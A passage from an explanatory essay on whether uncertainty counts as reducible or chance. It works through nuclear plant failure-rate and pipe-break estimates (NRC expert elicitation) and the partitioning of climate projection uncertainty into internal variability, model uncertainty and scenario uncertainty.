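The relative uncertainty, 1/√α, does not depend on β, so years without a failure lower the mean but only failures reduce the relative uncertainty. Halving it again would take 12 more failures, or about 1,500 component-years at the new mean rate. An industry with 100 valves could collect these in 15 years, while a plant with four valves would need 375.

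The NRC training lecture gives industry totals from 2015 that illustrate the same point. Service water pumps failed twice in about 16.3 million running hours. Standby pumps failed 48 times in about 438,000 hours, counting only the first hour after each start. If an analyst starts with very little information, and all pumps of one type share a single failure rate, the relative uncertainty in that rate after n failures is roughly 1/√n. Reliable equipment seldom fails, so its failure rate is hard to estimate. The uncertainty is about 70 per cent for the service water pumps and 14 per cent for the standby pumps, even though the service water pumps ran for 37 times as long.

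### An event expected once in a million reactor-years

The world's nuclear power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Suppose analysts expect a certain kind of accident once in a million reactor-years, and it has never happened. The table compares what they would learn from this record with what they learned about the valve.

| | Valve failure | Rare accident |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | α = 1, β = 100 years | α = 1, β = 1,000,000 years |
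| Record | 3 failures in 400 years | No accidents in 20,000 years |
| Posterior | α = 4, β = 500 years | α = 1, β = 1,020,000 years |
| Change in mean | Down 20 per cent | Down 2 per cent |
| Relative uncertainty before | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Relative uncertainty after | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Share of variance that a record this long removes on average | 80 per cent | 2 per cent |

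Another 20 years of operation at today's roughly 400 reactors would add around 8,000 reactor-years and should remove less than 1 per cent of the remaining variance in the accident rate. Under the 10 per cent threshold from the example of the two plant owners, uncertainty about the valve's failure rate is epistemic and uncertainty about the accident rate is aleatory, even though the analysts use the same method for both and began with the same relative uncertainty.

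An analyst who distrusts the prior can set an upper limit on the accident rate from the record alone. If the true rate is λ, the chance of no accidents in t reactor-years is e^(−λt). This chance is 5 per cent when λt is 2.996, so after t reactor-years without an accident, the analyst can rule out rates above about 3/t with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20,000 reactor-years, the limit is 3/20,000, or 150 accidents per million reactor-years, which is 150 times the rate the analysts expect.

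Lowering the limit to one per million would take 3 million accident-free reactor-years, or about 7,500 years with today's number of reactors. If the true rate were exactly one per million, the attempt would probably fail, because three accidents would occur on average in that time and the chance of seeing none would be only 5 per cent.

A record that long would also be hard to interpret, because the rule assumes a constant rate, and owners would replace every reactor many times with different materials and operators. Collecting the data quickly would require far more reactors, for example 150,000 running for 20 years. The uncertainty is reducible in principle, but only with an industry hundreds of times the size of the real one.

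The two calculations also give different answers today. After 20,000 accident-free years, the analyst who uses the prior is 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 2.9 per million. The limit from the record alone is about 50 times higher. The difference comes entirely from the prior, which has the same weight as a million unobserved reactor-years and has to be justified by something other than a count of accidents.

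### Pipe breaks that nobody has seen

The NRC had to find such support when it reconsidered its rules on loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a reactor loses cooling water through a break faster than its normal supply can replace it. The rules required emergency cooling systems to cope with every break up to the complete severing of the largest pipe in the reactor coolant system. The agency was considering basing the design on a smaller break, so it needed to know how the frequency of breaks depends on their size.

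No plant had ever had a medium or large break, so the NRC asked twelve experts to estimate how often such breaks would occur. It published the results in 2008 in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*. Staff first trained the experts to give numerical judgements and discussed common biases with them. Some of the experts then estimated break frequencies for a few well-defined base cases, using operating records or crack-growth calculations.

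Each expert next identified the pipes, materials and types of damage that mattered most, and estimated how their contribution compared with a base case. For each comparison, the expert gave a middle value, a low value that the truth had a 5 per cent chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Each expert then discussed the answers and the reasons for them in a day-long interview, and could revise them afterwards. Because experts tend to be overconfident, the project's analysts widened the ranges of experts who had given unusually narrow ones.

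The table gives the combined estimates for pressurised-water reactors, the more common of the two US types. Each row covers all breaks above the stated size, and the frequencies are per million reactor-years. The last column applies the rule of three to the mean.

| Break size (inches) | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile | Break-free reactor-years needed to rule out rates above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
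| 1/2 | 690 | 7,300 | 23,000 | Not applicable, as breaks have occurred |
| 1 5/8 | 7.6 | 640 | 2,400 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 16 | 61 | 190,000 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 1.9 million |
| 14 | 0.00041 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 15 million |
| 31 | 0.000035 | 0.029 | 0.081 | 100 million |

The 95th percentile is about 33 times the 5th for the smallest breaks, more than 400 times for 7-inch breaks, and about 2,300 times for 31-inch breaks. Experts also disagreed more about larger breaks, which were further from any recorded event.

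The NRC could check the experts' estimates against reported events only for small breaks. Events reported up to 2006 gave a rate of 3,600 breaks per million reactor-years, about half the experts' mean of 7,300. Most of these events were ruptures of the thin tubes in steam generators, for which the experts' estimate was close to the record (3,700 against 3,200). For all other small breaks, their estimate was almost five times the record. This gap does not show that the experts were wrong, because they expected more failures from a form of corrosion cracking that had recently appeared in these reactors. The close match for steam-generator tubes does not confirm their estimates for 31-inch pipes.

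If the only permitted data were counts of breaks, a strict feasibility definition would class uncertainty about breaks above 1 5/8 inches as epistemic and uncertainty about breaks above 3 inches as chance. Even if all 20,000 reactor-years had come from pressurised-water reactors, a record with no breaks above 1 5/8 inches would rule out only rates above 150 per million reactor-years. That would exclude a large part of the experts' range, which extends to 2,400. For breaks above 3 inches, the whole range in the table is already below 150, so the record would not narrow it. The experts, however, estimated both rates from the same kinds of knowledge about the same plants.

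### Learning about breaks from leaks and cracks

Cracks and leaks also provide data, and plants find them much more often than breaks. An international database held records of about 4,600 piping failures by June 2004, nearly twice as many as in 1998. It covers less critical pipes as well as those that carry reactor coolant.

A 1999 NRC study estimated the frequency of medium and large pipe breaks by multiplying the leak rate by the probability that a break would occur instead of a leak. It took this probability to be 2.5 divided by the pipe's diameter in millimetres, which is one in 40 for a 100-millimetre pipe. For pipes wider than 250 millimetres, the study kept the probability at one in 100, although the formula would have made it smaller.

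The estimates changed greatly as analysts found more relevant data. In 1975, when there were fewer than 200 reactor-years of experience, the first major US study relied mainly on data from oil and gas pipelines and estimated 300 large breaks per million reactor-years. The 1999 study drew on 3,362 reactor-years at pressurised-water reactors and estimated 3.6 per million. A record of that length with no breaks would by itself rule out only rates above about 900 per million. The most comparable estimate from the expert panel, for breaks above 7 inches, is 1.6 per million.

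Much of this uncertainty is what Young calls mechanism-reducible, meaning that a different source of data might reduce it even though more years without a break would hardly change it. The uncertainty could therefore still count as epistemic under a feasibility definition if the acquisition class includes leak records, weld inspections and laboratory tests. It is less clear how much these sources can reduce the uncertainty.

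Leak records do not show how often pipes break without leaking first. Hydrogen explosions broke pipes at the Hamaoka plant in Japan and the Brunsbüttel plant in Germany, and an 18-inch feedwater pipe at the Surry plant in Virginia burst in 1986 after corrosion had thinned it. The formula for estimating break rates from leak rates is based on fatigue cracks, and the NRC does not expect it to hold for other kinds of damage.

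Crack-growth calculations have the opposite problem. They can represent a specific kind of damage in detail, but their results depend heavily on the assumptions. In one example, the probability that a leaking pipe would break differed by a factor of up to 100,000 depending on whether the crack was in tough base steel or weaker weld metal.

Past rates can also mislead. In the early 1980s, inspectors of boiling-water reactors, the other US type, found corrosion cracks at about ten times the earlier rate. The problem took roughly four years to diagnose and bring under control, and cracking then fell below its level before the increase. A long record from before the increase would have given a precise estimate of a rate that no longer applied.

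Research had changed the estimates a lot by 2008, but the experts' range for breaks above 7 inches still spanned a factor of more than 400. Nobody can say in advance how much of that range another ten years of research would remove. Anyone using a feasibility definition has to forecast that reduction before labeling the uncertainty as epistemic or not, and for rare events the forecast may be as uncertain as the failure rate.

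### Chance or ignorance?

Some engineers do classify uncertainty by whether people can reduce it. In an email to Joshua Kaizer of the NRC, which appears in Kaizer's *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2020), Edoardo Patelli welcomes a definition based on reducibility as simple and intuitive. Patelli concludes that analysts should treat uncertainty in collected data, such as that from a sensor's limited precision, as aleatory because nobody can reduce or avoid it. But a more expensive sensor may be more precise, so this classification also depends partly on the budget.

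Classifying the uncertainty about pipe breaks as chance would have practical advantages. A plant manager who reads that an uncertainty is "reducible" may reasonably ask what it would cost to reduce it, and no plant could pay for enough years of operating data to make a difference. For a single plant, the label may not even affect the main number. As with the coin of unknown bias, the average is the same either way, about 1.6 chances in a million of a break above 7 inches next year.

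Many NRC decisions use only such averages. According to Drouin and colleagues, many acceptance guidelines limit the mean of quantities such as core damage frequency, not their upper percentiles. Calculating the mean can still require analysts to track which estimates depend on the same unknown rate, a relationship called state-of-knowledge correlation.

One reason to keep the uncertainty epistemic is that the experts disagreed about a break rate they did not know. The range from 0.014 to 6.1 per million reflects their uncertainty about the rate, not a physical process that makes it vary that much from year to year. If analysts treated 1.6 per million as the known rate and all the remaining uncertainty as chance, readers would not learn that the experts gave a rate above 6.1 a probability of about 5 per cent.

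The plant owner who prepares a PRA and the NRC, which reviews it, also have different resources. The NRC can commission fracture research and draw on international records, while the owner of one plant may have only its own inspections and published estimates. Under a feasibility definition, uncertainty about the same break rate could be aleatory in the owner's application and epistemic in the NRC's review, unless the two first agreed on whose budget counted.

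The labels would also change over time. A pipe-break rate that looked irreducible in 1975 would have become epistemic once analysts had enough leak records, and might become aleatory again if the research programme ended. A label based on the source of the uncertainty is easier to maintain in a document that engineers revise over decades. The owner can state separately what further data would cost and how much they would probably help. Keeping the epistemic label is therefore better for a PRA, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the data will be collected.

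### Deciding without the data

Regulators have to decide whether a plant is safe enough even when nobody can supply the missing data. One approach is bounding, in which the analyst replaces an unknown value with a deliberately pessimistic one. If the total risk is still acceptable, the true value does not matter for that decision. The rule that emergency cooling must handle a complete break of the largest pipe has a similar effect, because it applies however rare such a break is. Bounding works only for contributors to risk that someone has thought of, and it can be expensive. The NRC was considering a smaller design break partly because preparing for a break as unlikely as the largest one takes resources that might improve safety more elsewhere.

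Sensitivity studies repeat the calculation with other credible assumptions. Of these, the method of combining the experts' answers affected the pipe-break estimates most. The NRC mainly used the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If one expert says 0.01 breaks per million reactor-years and another says 10, the geometric mean is about 0.3 and the ordinary average is about 5. Using the ordinary average on the real answers also gave much higher means and 95th percentiles.

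More data about pipes would not settle which method is right. The NRC declined to recommend one set of estimates for every use, and its staff considered all the sensitivity studies when they chose break sizes for the proposed rule.

Analysts who can afford experiments can sometimes measure the error in a model. The NRC lecture, for example, compares measured speeds of fire along electrical cables with the predictions of a formula. The median estimate was that fire spreads about 15 times as fast as the formula predicts, with a 90 per cent range of about 4 to 57 times. Analysts can use that result to correct the formula's predictions with a stated uncertainty, and it gives them a good reason to look for a better formula.

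Analysts may also adopt what Drouin and colleagues call a consensus model, one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. They then need not consider alternative models, but they must still allow for uncertainty in the model's parameters. Adopting a consensus model can end a dispute without new data, so its value depends on how good the reasons for the agreement were. Drouin and colleagues tie the consensus to a specific application, because a model's limitations may be acceptable for one use but not another. They also warn that a pessimistic consensus model can hide other contributors to the risk.

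None of these methods can deal with failures that nobody has imagined. For those, the NRC relies on safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster. It also expects plants to monitor performance after a change, in case the change has effects the analysis missed.

The NRC requires less evidence from an owner whose estimated risk is well below the acceptance guideline than from one whose estimate is near or above it. If the uncertainty could push the estimate over the guideline, the owner can refine the PRA, ask for a smaller change or add compensating safety measures. An owner who cannot get better data on a failure rate may still be able to make the plant's risk less dependent on that rate.

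## How the time horizon moves the line: internal variability and model uncertainty in climate projections

Nuclear analysts learn slowly about rare failures because operating experience builds up slowly. For climate scientists, the usefulness of data also depends on how far ahead they are looking. Measurements of today's ocean can improve a forecast for the next ten years but add almost nothing to one for the 2060s. Research on clouds could improve projections for every future decade, but nobody knows how long it will take. A feasibility definition of epistemic uncertainty therefore has to specify both the period a projection covers and the date by which someone needs the answer.

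Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in regional climate predictions*, estimated how much of the uncertainty in temperature projections climate science might remove. They distinguished three sources:

- internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate system produces without any outside forcing
- model uncertainty, the spread between climate models given the same forcing
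- scenario uncertainty, which comes from future human choices, mainly about greenhouse gas emissions.

A forcing is anything that changes the balance between the energy the planet receives and the energy it loses, such as added carbon dioxide.

### Splitting the spread between projections

Hawkins and Sutton used 15 climate models, each run once under a high, a medium and a low emissions scenario, which gave them 45 projections. They fitted a smooth curve (a fourth-order polynomial) to each projection from 1950 to 2099. The temperature X for climate model m, scenario s and year t then has three parts:

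X(m, s, t) = i(m, s) + x(m, s, t) + ε(m, s, t)

Here i is a reference temperature, usually the 1971–2000 average, x is the smooth change from it, and ε (epsilon) is the remaining variation around that smooth change.

They gave more weight to climate models that reproduced the warming already observed:

w(m) = 1 / (x_obs + |x(m, 2000) − x_obs|)

The observed warming by 2000, x_obs, was 0.25°C above the 1971–2000 average. A climate model that matched it exactly has a weight of 1/0.25, or 4. One that simulated 0.50°C of warming has a weight of 1/(0.25 + 0.25), or 2, so it counts half as much. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the normalized weights W(m), which add up to one.

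The three sources of uncertainty are then:

V = average over climate models of Var(ε)

M(t) = average over scenarios of the weighted variance of x between climate models

S(t) = variance between scenarios of Σ W(m) x(m, s, t)

V is internal variability, M is model uncertainty and S is scenario uncertainty. The sum in the last formula is the weighted average projection for one scenario. The total variance is:

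T(t) = V + M(t) + S(t)

Suppose two equally weighted climate models project warming of 1.0 and 1.4°C under low emissions, and 1.6 and 2.2°C under high emissions. The variance between the models is 0.04 under low emissions and 0.09 under high emissions, so M, their average, is 0.065. The scenario averages are 1.2 and 1.9°C, so S, the variance between them, is 0.1225. If ten-year averages vary around the curves with a standard deviation of 0.05°C, V is 0.0025. The total is 0.19, of which internal variability makes up about 1 per cent, model uncertainty 34 per cent and scenario uncertainty 64 per cent.

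The method assumes that V stays constant over time and that the three sources do not interact. It also measures how much projections differ from each other, which may not match how far they are from the truth. M does not include any error that all 15 climate models share. Hawkins and Sutton thought each of their estimates was probably a lower limit.

### How the shares change with time and place

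Hawkins and Sutton calculated the split for ten-year average temperatures in 180 regions of equal area.

| Decade ahead | Internal variability | Model uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40–60 per cent of the total in most regions, and more in North Africa and northern Europe | Most of the rest | Very small |
| Fourth | Minor | Largest source almost everywhere, and over 70 per cent at high latitudes | Growing |
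| Ninth | Minor | Still largest at high latitudes | Largest over much of the globe |

Internal variability accounts for a smaller share of total uncertainty at longer time horizons because it stays roughly the same size while model and scenario uncertainty grow. Climate models disagree more as the forcing increases, and emissions scenarios take decades to produce clearly different temperatures.

Averaging over a larger area or a longer period cancels out some of the fluctuations, so internal variability matters more for the British Isles than for the whole globe. It also matters more for rain than for temperature. *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2011) found that internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty everywhere for the first decade, and in many regions until the third.

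V and M resemble the aleatory and epistemic parts of the variance in the pump example, with climate models in place of possible failure rates. This resemblance doesn't by itself show that internal variability is irreducible chance or that model uncertainty is reducible ignorance. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026) treats internal variability as "aleatoric" and offers a statistical method for extracting it from sets of climate-model runs.

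Hawkins and Sutton, however, describe both internal variability and model uncertainty as "potentially reducible" through progress in climate science.

### Internal variability that ocean measurements can reduce

The ocean changes slowly, so its present state affects the climate for years. Ordinary climate projections don't start from that state, so a run may have a warm tropical Pacific in a year when the real one is cold. Forecasters can instead start the climate model from measurements, as they do for weather forecasts. Climate scientists usually call these initialised forecasts "predictions" and the others "projections".

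*Improved Surface Temperature Prediction for the Coming Decade from a Global Climate Model* (Smith, Cusack and colleagues, 2007) described an early system that predicted both internal variability and the response to forcing. The system forecast that internal variability would partly offset global warming for the next few years. According to Hawkins and Sutton, starting the system's forecasts from observations cut the error variance for ten-year global temperature by 50 per cent in the first decade. They assumed that this gain would shrink to zero by year 20, and called the result an illustrative estimate from just one climate model.

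Suppose internal variability makes up half of the total variance for the next decade, and feasible ocean measurements could remove half of that variability. The measurements would then reduce the total variance by a quarter. For the fourth decade ahead, the same measurements would remove none of the internal variability. Under a feasibility definition, half of the internal variability is therefore epistemic in the first decade and all of it is aleatory in the fourth, even though the fluctuations have the same physical causes in both.

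Internal variability changes gradually from epistemic to aleatory as the time horizon lengthens. If the gain falls in a straight line from 50 per cent in year 5 to zero in year 20, it will be 20 per cent in year 14 and 10 per cent in year 17. Internal variability would then become aleatory after year 17 with the 10 per cent threshold from the pump example, or after year 14 with a 20 per cent threshold.

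These figures are rough, partly because they come from one system. The 50 per cent applies to the global average, and chaos limits the possible improvement more in smaller regions. Some of the improvement may also have come from correcting errors in how the climate model responds to forcing, since the forecast error includes both those errors and internal variability. For regional forecasts, Hawkins and Sutton used a more modest example. If initialisation removed 20 per cent of the internal variability, the total variance for the next decade would fall by 8 to 12 per cent in most regions.

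The label also depends on when someone asks. Ocean measurements made in 2026 won't help predict fluctuations in 2057–2066, the fourth decade ahead. In 2056, those years will be the next decade, and measurements made then should help. As with next year's discharge of the Amazon, part of what looks like chance becomes reducible as the date approaches. This helps a city that can wait until 2056 to decide whether to raise its sea wall, but not one that has to choose a permanent height now.

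### How much the starting state matters

On the blog Climate Lab Book, Ed Hawkins described an experiment that separates the effect of the ocean's starting state from the effect of chaos. The team used FAMOUS, a fast climate model with a coarse grid, and increased carbon dioxide by 1 per cent a year in every run. One set of runs started from 30 different ocean states. Each of three other sets had 50 or 100 runs that started from a single ocean state and differed only by a tiny change in sea temperature at one point.

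Across the 30 ocean states, the chance of a cooling trend over the first 20 years was around 20 per cent in many places outside the tropics. In Europe, it was 0 per cent for some ocean states and 50 per cent for others. A forecaster who knew the ocean state could therefore say much more about the next two decades than one who did not.

Suppose the ocean is equally likely to be in a state that gives Europe no chance of cooling or one that gives it a 50 per cent chance. Before the ocean is measured, the chance of cooling is 25 per cent, and the variance of this yes-or-no outcome is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Once measurements identify the state, the variance is zero in the first state and 0.25 in the second, which averages 0.125. Measuring the ocean therefore removes a third of the variance on average, and the rest is due to chaos.

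FAMOUS has unusually large internal variability and is simpler than the climate models used for major assessments, so the numbers may not apply to the real Europe. The experiment also assumes perfect knowledge of the ocean state. Hawkins calls the spread caused by tiny changes in the starting state an "irreducible limit", because nobody can predict the chaotic fluctuations of the atmosphere.

### A climate model can exaggerate chance

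Researchers usually estimate this limit by running a climate model many times and measuring how much the results scatter. The estimate will be too high if the model misses part of what makes the real climate predictable.

Smith, Scaife and colleagues (2020), in *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply*, found evidence of such an error by comparing retrospective forecasts for the previous six decades with what happened. Decade-to-decade changes in winter climate around the North Atlantic were highly predictable, even though individual runs disagreed and the raw forecasts did poorly.

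The problem concerned the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that affects how mild and wet European winters are. The climate models reproduced its predictable signal at only about a tenth of the correct strength, so random fluctuations hid it in any single run. Averaging many runs reveals the signal, because the random part of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. A signal one-tenth as strong therefore needs 100 times as many runs.

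Smith, Scaife and colleagues averaged the available runs and scaled up the average to match the observed strength of the signal. They then kept only the runs whose North Atlantic Oscillation was close to this corrected forecast. This greatly improved ten-year predictions of winter climate in Europe and eastern North America.

An analyst who relied on the scatter between runs would have attributed most of these winter changes to chance. To do better, the forecasters needed more runs and a correction for the climate models' error, but no new kind of ocean measurement. A definition based on data collection leaves out both of these improvements. The result covers only one region and one season, so it does not show that climate models underestimate predictability everywhere.

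### Counting chance with large ensembles

Hawkins and Sutton had only one run per climate model for each scenario, so they had to estimate which part of each run was a response to forcing. They did this by fitting a smooth curve to the run, but a slow natural fluctuation can also shape that curve and be counted as part of the response. Two runs of the same climate model would then appear to show different effects of greenhouse gases, although they differ only by chance.

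Researchers can avoid this problem with a large ensemble, in which they run one climate model many times with the same forcing and slightly different starting states. The average of the runs estimates the response to forcing, and the scatter around the average is internal variability. *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) used ensembles from seven climate models, with 16 to 100 runs each.

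They tested the older method by applying it to runs of a single climate model as if each run came from a different model. The true model uncertainty was zero, so any model uncertainty in the result was an error. For global temperature, the error peaked at about 10 per cent of the total uncertainty around 2020. For the British Isles, it peaked at between 10 and 50 per cent, depending on which climate model they used.

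For rain and snow in the fourth decade, the curve-fitting method attributed a global average of 59 per cent of the uncertainty to differences between climate models. The estimate from the large ensembles was 34 per cent. Anyone who read "model uncertainty" as "reducible uncertainty" would have overestimated how much improving climate models could help.

*Uncertainty in wind and solar projections depends on global and regional climate models* (2026) compares 31 combinations of a global and a regional climate model, with one run of each, so the shares of uncertainty it attributes to the choice of climate model include some internal variability. More runs of each combination would let researchers separate the two, but wouldn't make the future any more predictable.

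Lehner and colleagues also repeated the split with two generations of climate models from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres run their models under common scenarios. The table gives global averages of the regional shares for temperature, in per cent. The internal variability share is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100.

| Source and generation | 2015–2024 | 2045–2054 | 2085–2094 |
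|---|---|---|---|
| Internal variability, CMIP5 | 55 | 9 | 2 |
| Internal variability, CMIP6 | 58 | 9 | 1 |
| Model uncertainty, CMIP5 | 14 | 26 | 24 |
| Model uncertainty, CMIP6 | 40 | 65 | 45 |
| Scenario uncertainty, CMIP5 | 31 | 65 | 74 |
| Scenario uncertainty, CMIP6 | 2 | 26 | 54 |

Model uncertainty dominates by the fourth decade in CMIP6, the newer generation of climate models, but not in CMIP5. One reason is that the CMIP6 models disagree more about warming. Another is that the CMIP5 scenarios begin to diverge after 2005 and the CMIP6 scenarios only after 2014, so scenario uncertainty has had more time to grow in CMIP5. Internal variability accounts for nearly the same share of total uncertainty in both generations.

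Estimates of the size of internal variability differ between climate models. Its share of the uncertainty in global temperature at the beginning of the century varies by almost 50 percentage points across the seven large ensembles. For summer rain in the Sahel, the share ranges from about 40 to 80 per cent in the first half of the century. Scientists can reduce uncertainty about the size of the fluctuations even where they cannot predict them.

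Climate scientists often call internal variability irreducible, but the more careful statements include a time limit. Lehner and colleagues write that it is "inherently irreducible on timescales after which initial condition information has been lost", and that the atmosphere typically loses this information in a few years or less. *Insights from earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects*, by Deser, Lehner and colleagues, refers to "irreducible limits" on accuracy, especially for regions and decades. *Framing, Context and Methods*, by Chen, Rojas and colleagues in the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), states that internal variations "cannot usually be reduced", but that advances in decadal prediction might narrow the uncertainty for a few years ahead.

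### Predictions in 2026

Initialised forecasts are now routine. The UK Met Office produces one each year for the WMO, the United Nations weather agency. The 2026 edition predicts that each year from 2026 to 2030 will be between 1.3 and 1.9°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. It gives an 86 per cent chance that at least one of them will be warmer than 2024, the warmest year so far. The temperature range reflects continued warming as well as internal variability, so it does not show how much the ocean measurements reduced the uncertainty from internal variability.

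Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, report that machine-learning systems now rival physics-based ones for forecasts up to about a month ahead. Recent experiments with these systems suggest that the atmosphere may be predictable beyond two weeks if researchers optimise the starting conditions.

This second result may not carry over to real forecasts. Beucler and colleagues point out that systems trained on reconstructions of past weather can have a weak or absent "butterfly effect", meaning that small initial differences do not grow as they would in the real atmosphere, which could make the weather look more predictable than it is. North Atlantic winters are an example of the opposite error, where a model makes the climate look less predictable than it is. Neither kind of model is therefore enough on its own to determine how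 much of the climate is chance, and forecasters have to compare the models' predictions with what happens.

The evidence for the slower ocean is mixed. *Samudra 2* (2026), which presents a machine-learned ocean model, cites earlier systems that have predicted the global ocean over seasons to a decade and made skilful El Niño forecasts over several years. *HClimRep-Ocean* (2026) tested another machine-learned ocean model over much shorter periods, from 329 starting dates, and compared its forecasts with damped persistence, a simple rule under which the initial departure from normal gradually fades.

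The machine-learned model predicted currents better than the rule did, but the rule was 14 to 18 per cent more accurate for surface temperature and salinity. The model was tested without information about the changing atmosphere above the ocean, which strongly affects both temperature and salinity. Better data about the atmosphere might help, but a real forecaster would have to predict the atmosphere too.

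Better forecasts of this kind mainly reduce the uncertainty from internal variability. Beucler and colleagues consider it infeasible to learn from observations alone how the climate will respond to future forcing, because many of the relevant conditions have never occurred. Like Young's observations from the other region, these data are missing, but nobody can collect them until the climate has changed.

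### Climate sensitivity since 1990

Model uncertainty poses the opposite difficulty from internal variability. Chen and colleagues say that it "can in principle be reduced", and Hawkins and Sutton saw potential to reduce it for every future decade, but the history of estimates of equilibrium climate sensitivity shows how long that can take.

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the average surface temperature after the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. A simple equation in Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, shows what determines it:

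C dT/dt = F − λT

T is the warming, C is the heat capacity of the climate system, F is the forcing, and λ (lambda, not the pump's failure rate here) is how much extra heat the planet sheds per degree of warming. Warming stops when λT equals F. Doubling carbon dioxide gives a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre, so climate sensitivity is about 4/λ.

Dividing by λ makes high values of climate sensitivity hard to rule out. If λ falls from 2.0 to 1.8, climate sensitivity rises from 2.0 to 2.2°C. If λ falls from 1.0 to 0.8, climate sensitivity rises from 4 to 5°C. The same error in λ changes climate sensitivity about four and a half times as much in the second case. Values of λ differ between climate models mainly because the models simulate different cloud responses to warming.

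The table shows how the assessed range has changed. For the IPCC, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent.

| Assessment | Likely range (°C) | Width (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 (without a stated probability) | 3.0 |
| IPCC, 1990, 1995 and 2001 | 1.5–4.5 | 3.0 |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2.0–4.5 | 2.5 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | 3.0 |
| Sherwood and others, 2020 | 2.6–3.9 | 1.3 |
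| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4.0 | 1.5 |

The IPCC's range for climate sensitivity was as wide in 2013 as in 1990, but had halved by 2021. If the shape of the probability distribution stayed the same, this removed three quarters of the variance. A planner in 1990 who needed an answer by 2005 would have seen no narrowing, while one who could wait until 2021 would have seen the range halve. Under a feasibility definition, uncertainty about the same physical quantity was therefore aleatory for the first planner and epistemic for the second, though neither could have known this in 1990.

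New observations accounted for only part of the reduction. The 2020 assessment also combined evidence about physical processes, warming since the 19th century and ancient climates in one Bayesian analysis, whereas earlier assessments had mostly looked for agreement between separate estimates. Low values fitted the combined evidence badly, while high values were hard to explain physically and implied more warming since the last ice age than the evidence supports.

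Sherwood, who led that assessment, and Forest write that switching between two priors moved a limit of the range as much as leaving out a line of evidence. Experts could therefore narrow the range by agreeing on a prior, without collecting any data. Whether that would count as reducing epistemic uncertainty depends on whether they had a good reason to agree.

### Learning that widens the range

Scientists can also learn a lot while a published range stays the same width. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University quoted on the website Skeptical Science, considers the 1979 range far too narrow for what scientists knew then. If Dessler is right, the real uncertainty was already falling while the published range stayed the same.

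Research can also widen the published range. Hawkins and Sutton give the example of carbon-cycle feedbacks, in which warming changes how much carbon the land and ocean absorb. Climate models that leave out these feedbacks can't differ in how they represent them, so adding them can increase the spread. Bayes' theorem guarantees that data will reduce variance on average, but only if the analyst's starting assumptions include every possibility, so the guarantee doesn't apply when scientists discover that they left something out.

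The CMIP6 climate models had a wider range of climate sensitivities than the CMIP5 models, even though the IPCC halved its own range in the same period. Someone who measured ignorance by the spread between models would therefore have concluded that it had grown, contrary to the IPCC's assessment.

The assessment is the better guide here because it used evidence that the spread does not reflect. Lehner and colleagues found that climate models with faster warming from 1981 to 2014 tended to project more warming by 2100. When they gave less weight to climate models that did not match the observed warming, model uncertainty fell, more so for CMIP6. Chen and colleagues warn that the spread can also be too narrow, since climate models share some structural features and do not fully represent slow processes or tipping points.

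Sherwood and Forest doubt that the range has narrowed much since 2020. They argue that studies reporting a narrower range leave out uncertainty about their own assumptions. In one of these studies, Nicholas Lewis (2022) found a lower and narrower range, partly because he rejected the possibility that past patterns of ocean warming had hidden a high climate sensitivity. Lewis (2025) answered their criticism in a peer-reviewed comment.

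They expect further narrowing to be slow and to depend on which data scientists collect. More accurate records of past global temperature would make little difference, because other uncertainties are already much larger. Better knowledge of clouds, ancient climates and the effects of aerosols (fine particles that mostly cool the planet) would help more. Some of the most useful aerosol data would describe the air before industrialisation, when almost nobody measured it. Scientists can look for indirect traces of that air, but they can no longer measure it directly.

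How much a better climate model would help also depends on the region. According to *Towards predictive understanding of regional climate change* (Xie, Deser and colleagues, 2015), internal variability in the tropical atmosphere is small compared with the expected change. A better understanding of how ocean temperatures and winds affect each other would therefore narrow projections most in the tropics. Outside the tropics, large internal variability would remain.

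Hawkins and Sutton calculated in 2011 how much projections of regional rain and snow would improve if scientists eliminated model uncertainty. The ratio of the expected change to the remaining uncertainty rose only modestly, especially over the next few decades. Planners would still have a very uncertain forecast even if scientists removed all of the supposedly reducible uncertainty.

### Scenario uncertainty fits neither label

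Future emissions are poorly described as chance, because governments, companies and households will choose them and high-emissions futures do not occur with a stable frequency. Climate scientists do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so the variance S(t) measures the spread between a few selected futures. Hawkins and Sutton weight the three scenarios equally in the calculation, but Lehner and colleagues stress that the average of the scenarios is no more likely to occur than any one of them.

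Ignorance is also a poor description of scenario uncertainty, because emissions in 2080 depend on decisions that nobody has made. Climate sensitivity, though unknown, already has a value that scientists can try to discover. Chen and colleagues call scenario uncertainty "distinct" for this reason. Lehner and colleagues call it irreducible "from a climate science perspective", which leaves open whether someone else could reduce it.

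Scientists reduced this uncertainty in 2026, when they published seven new scenarios for the next generation of climate-model runs. *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time in four generations* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reported that warming by 2100 in the highest scenario had fallen from 4.6 to 3.3°C. The older high-emissions scenarios had assumed that coal use would grow and renewable energy would stay expensive, but neither happened. The climate scientist Christophe Cassou, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, credited political measures with moving the world away from the worst case.

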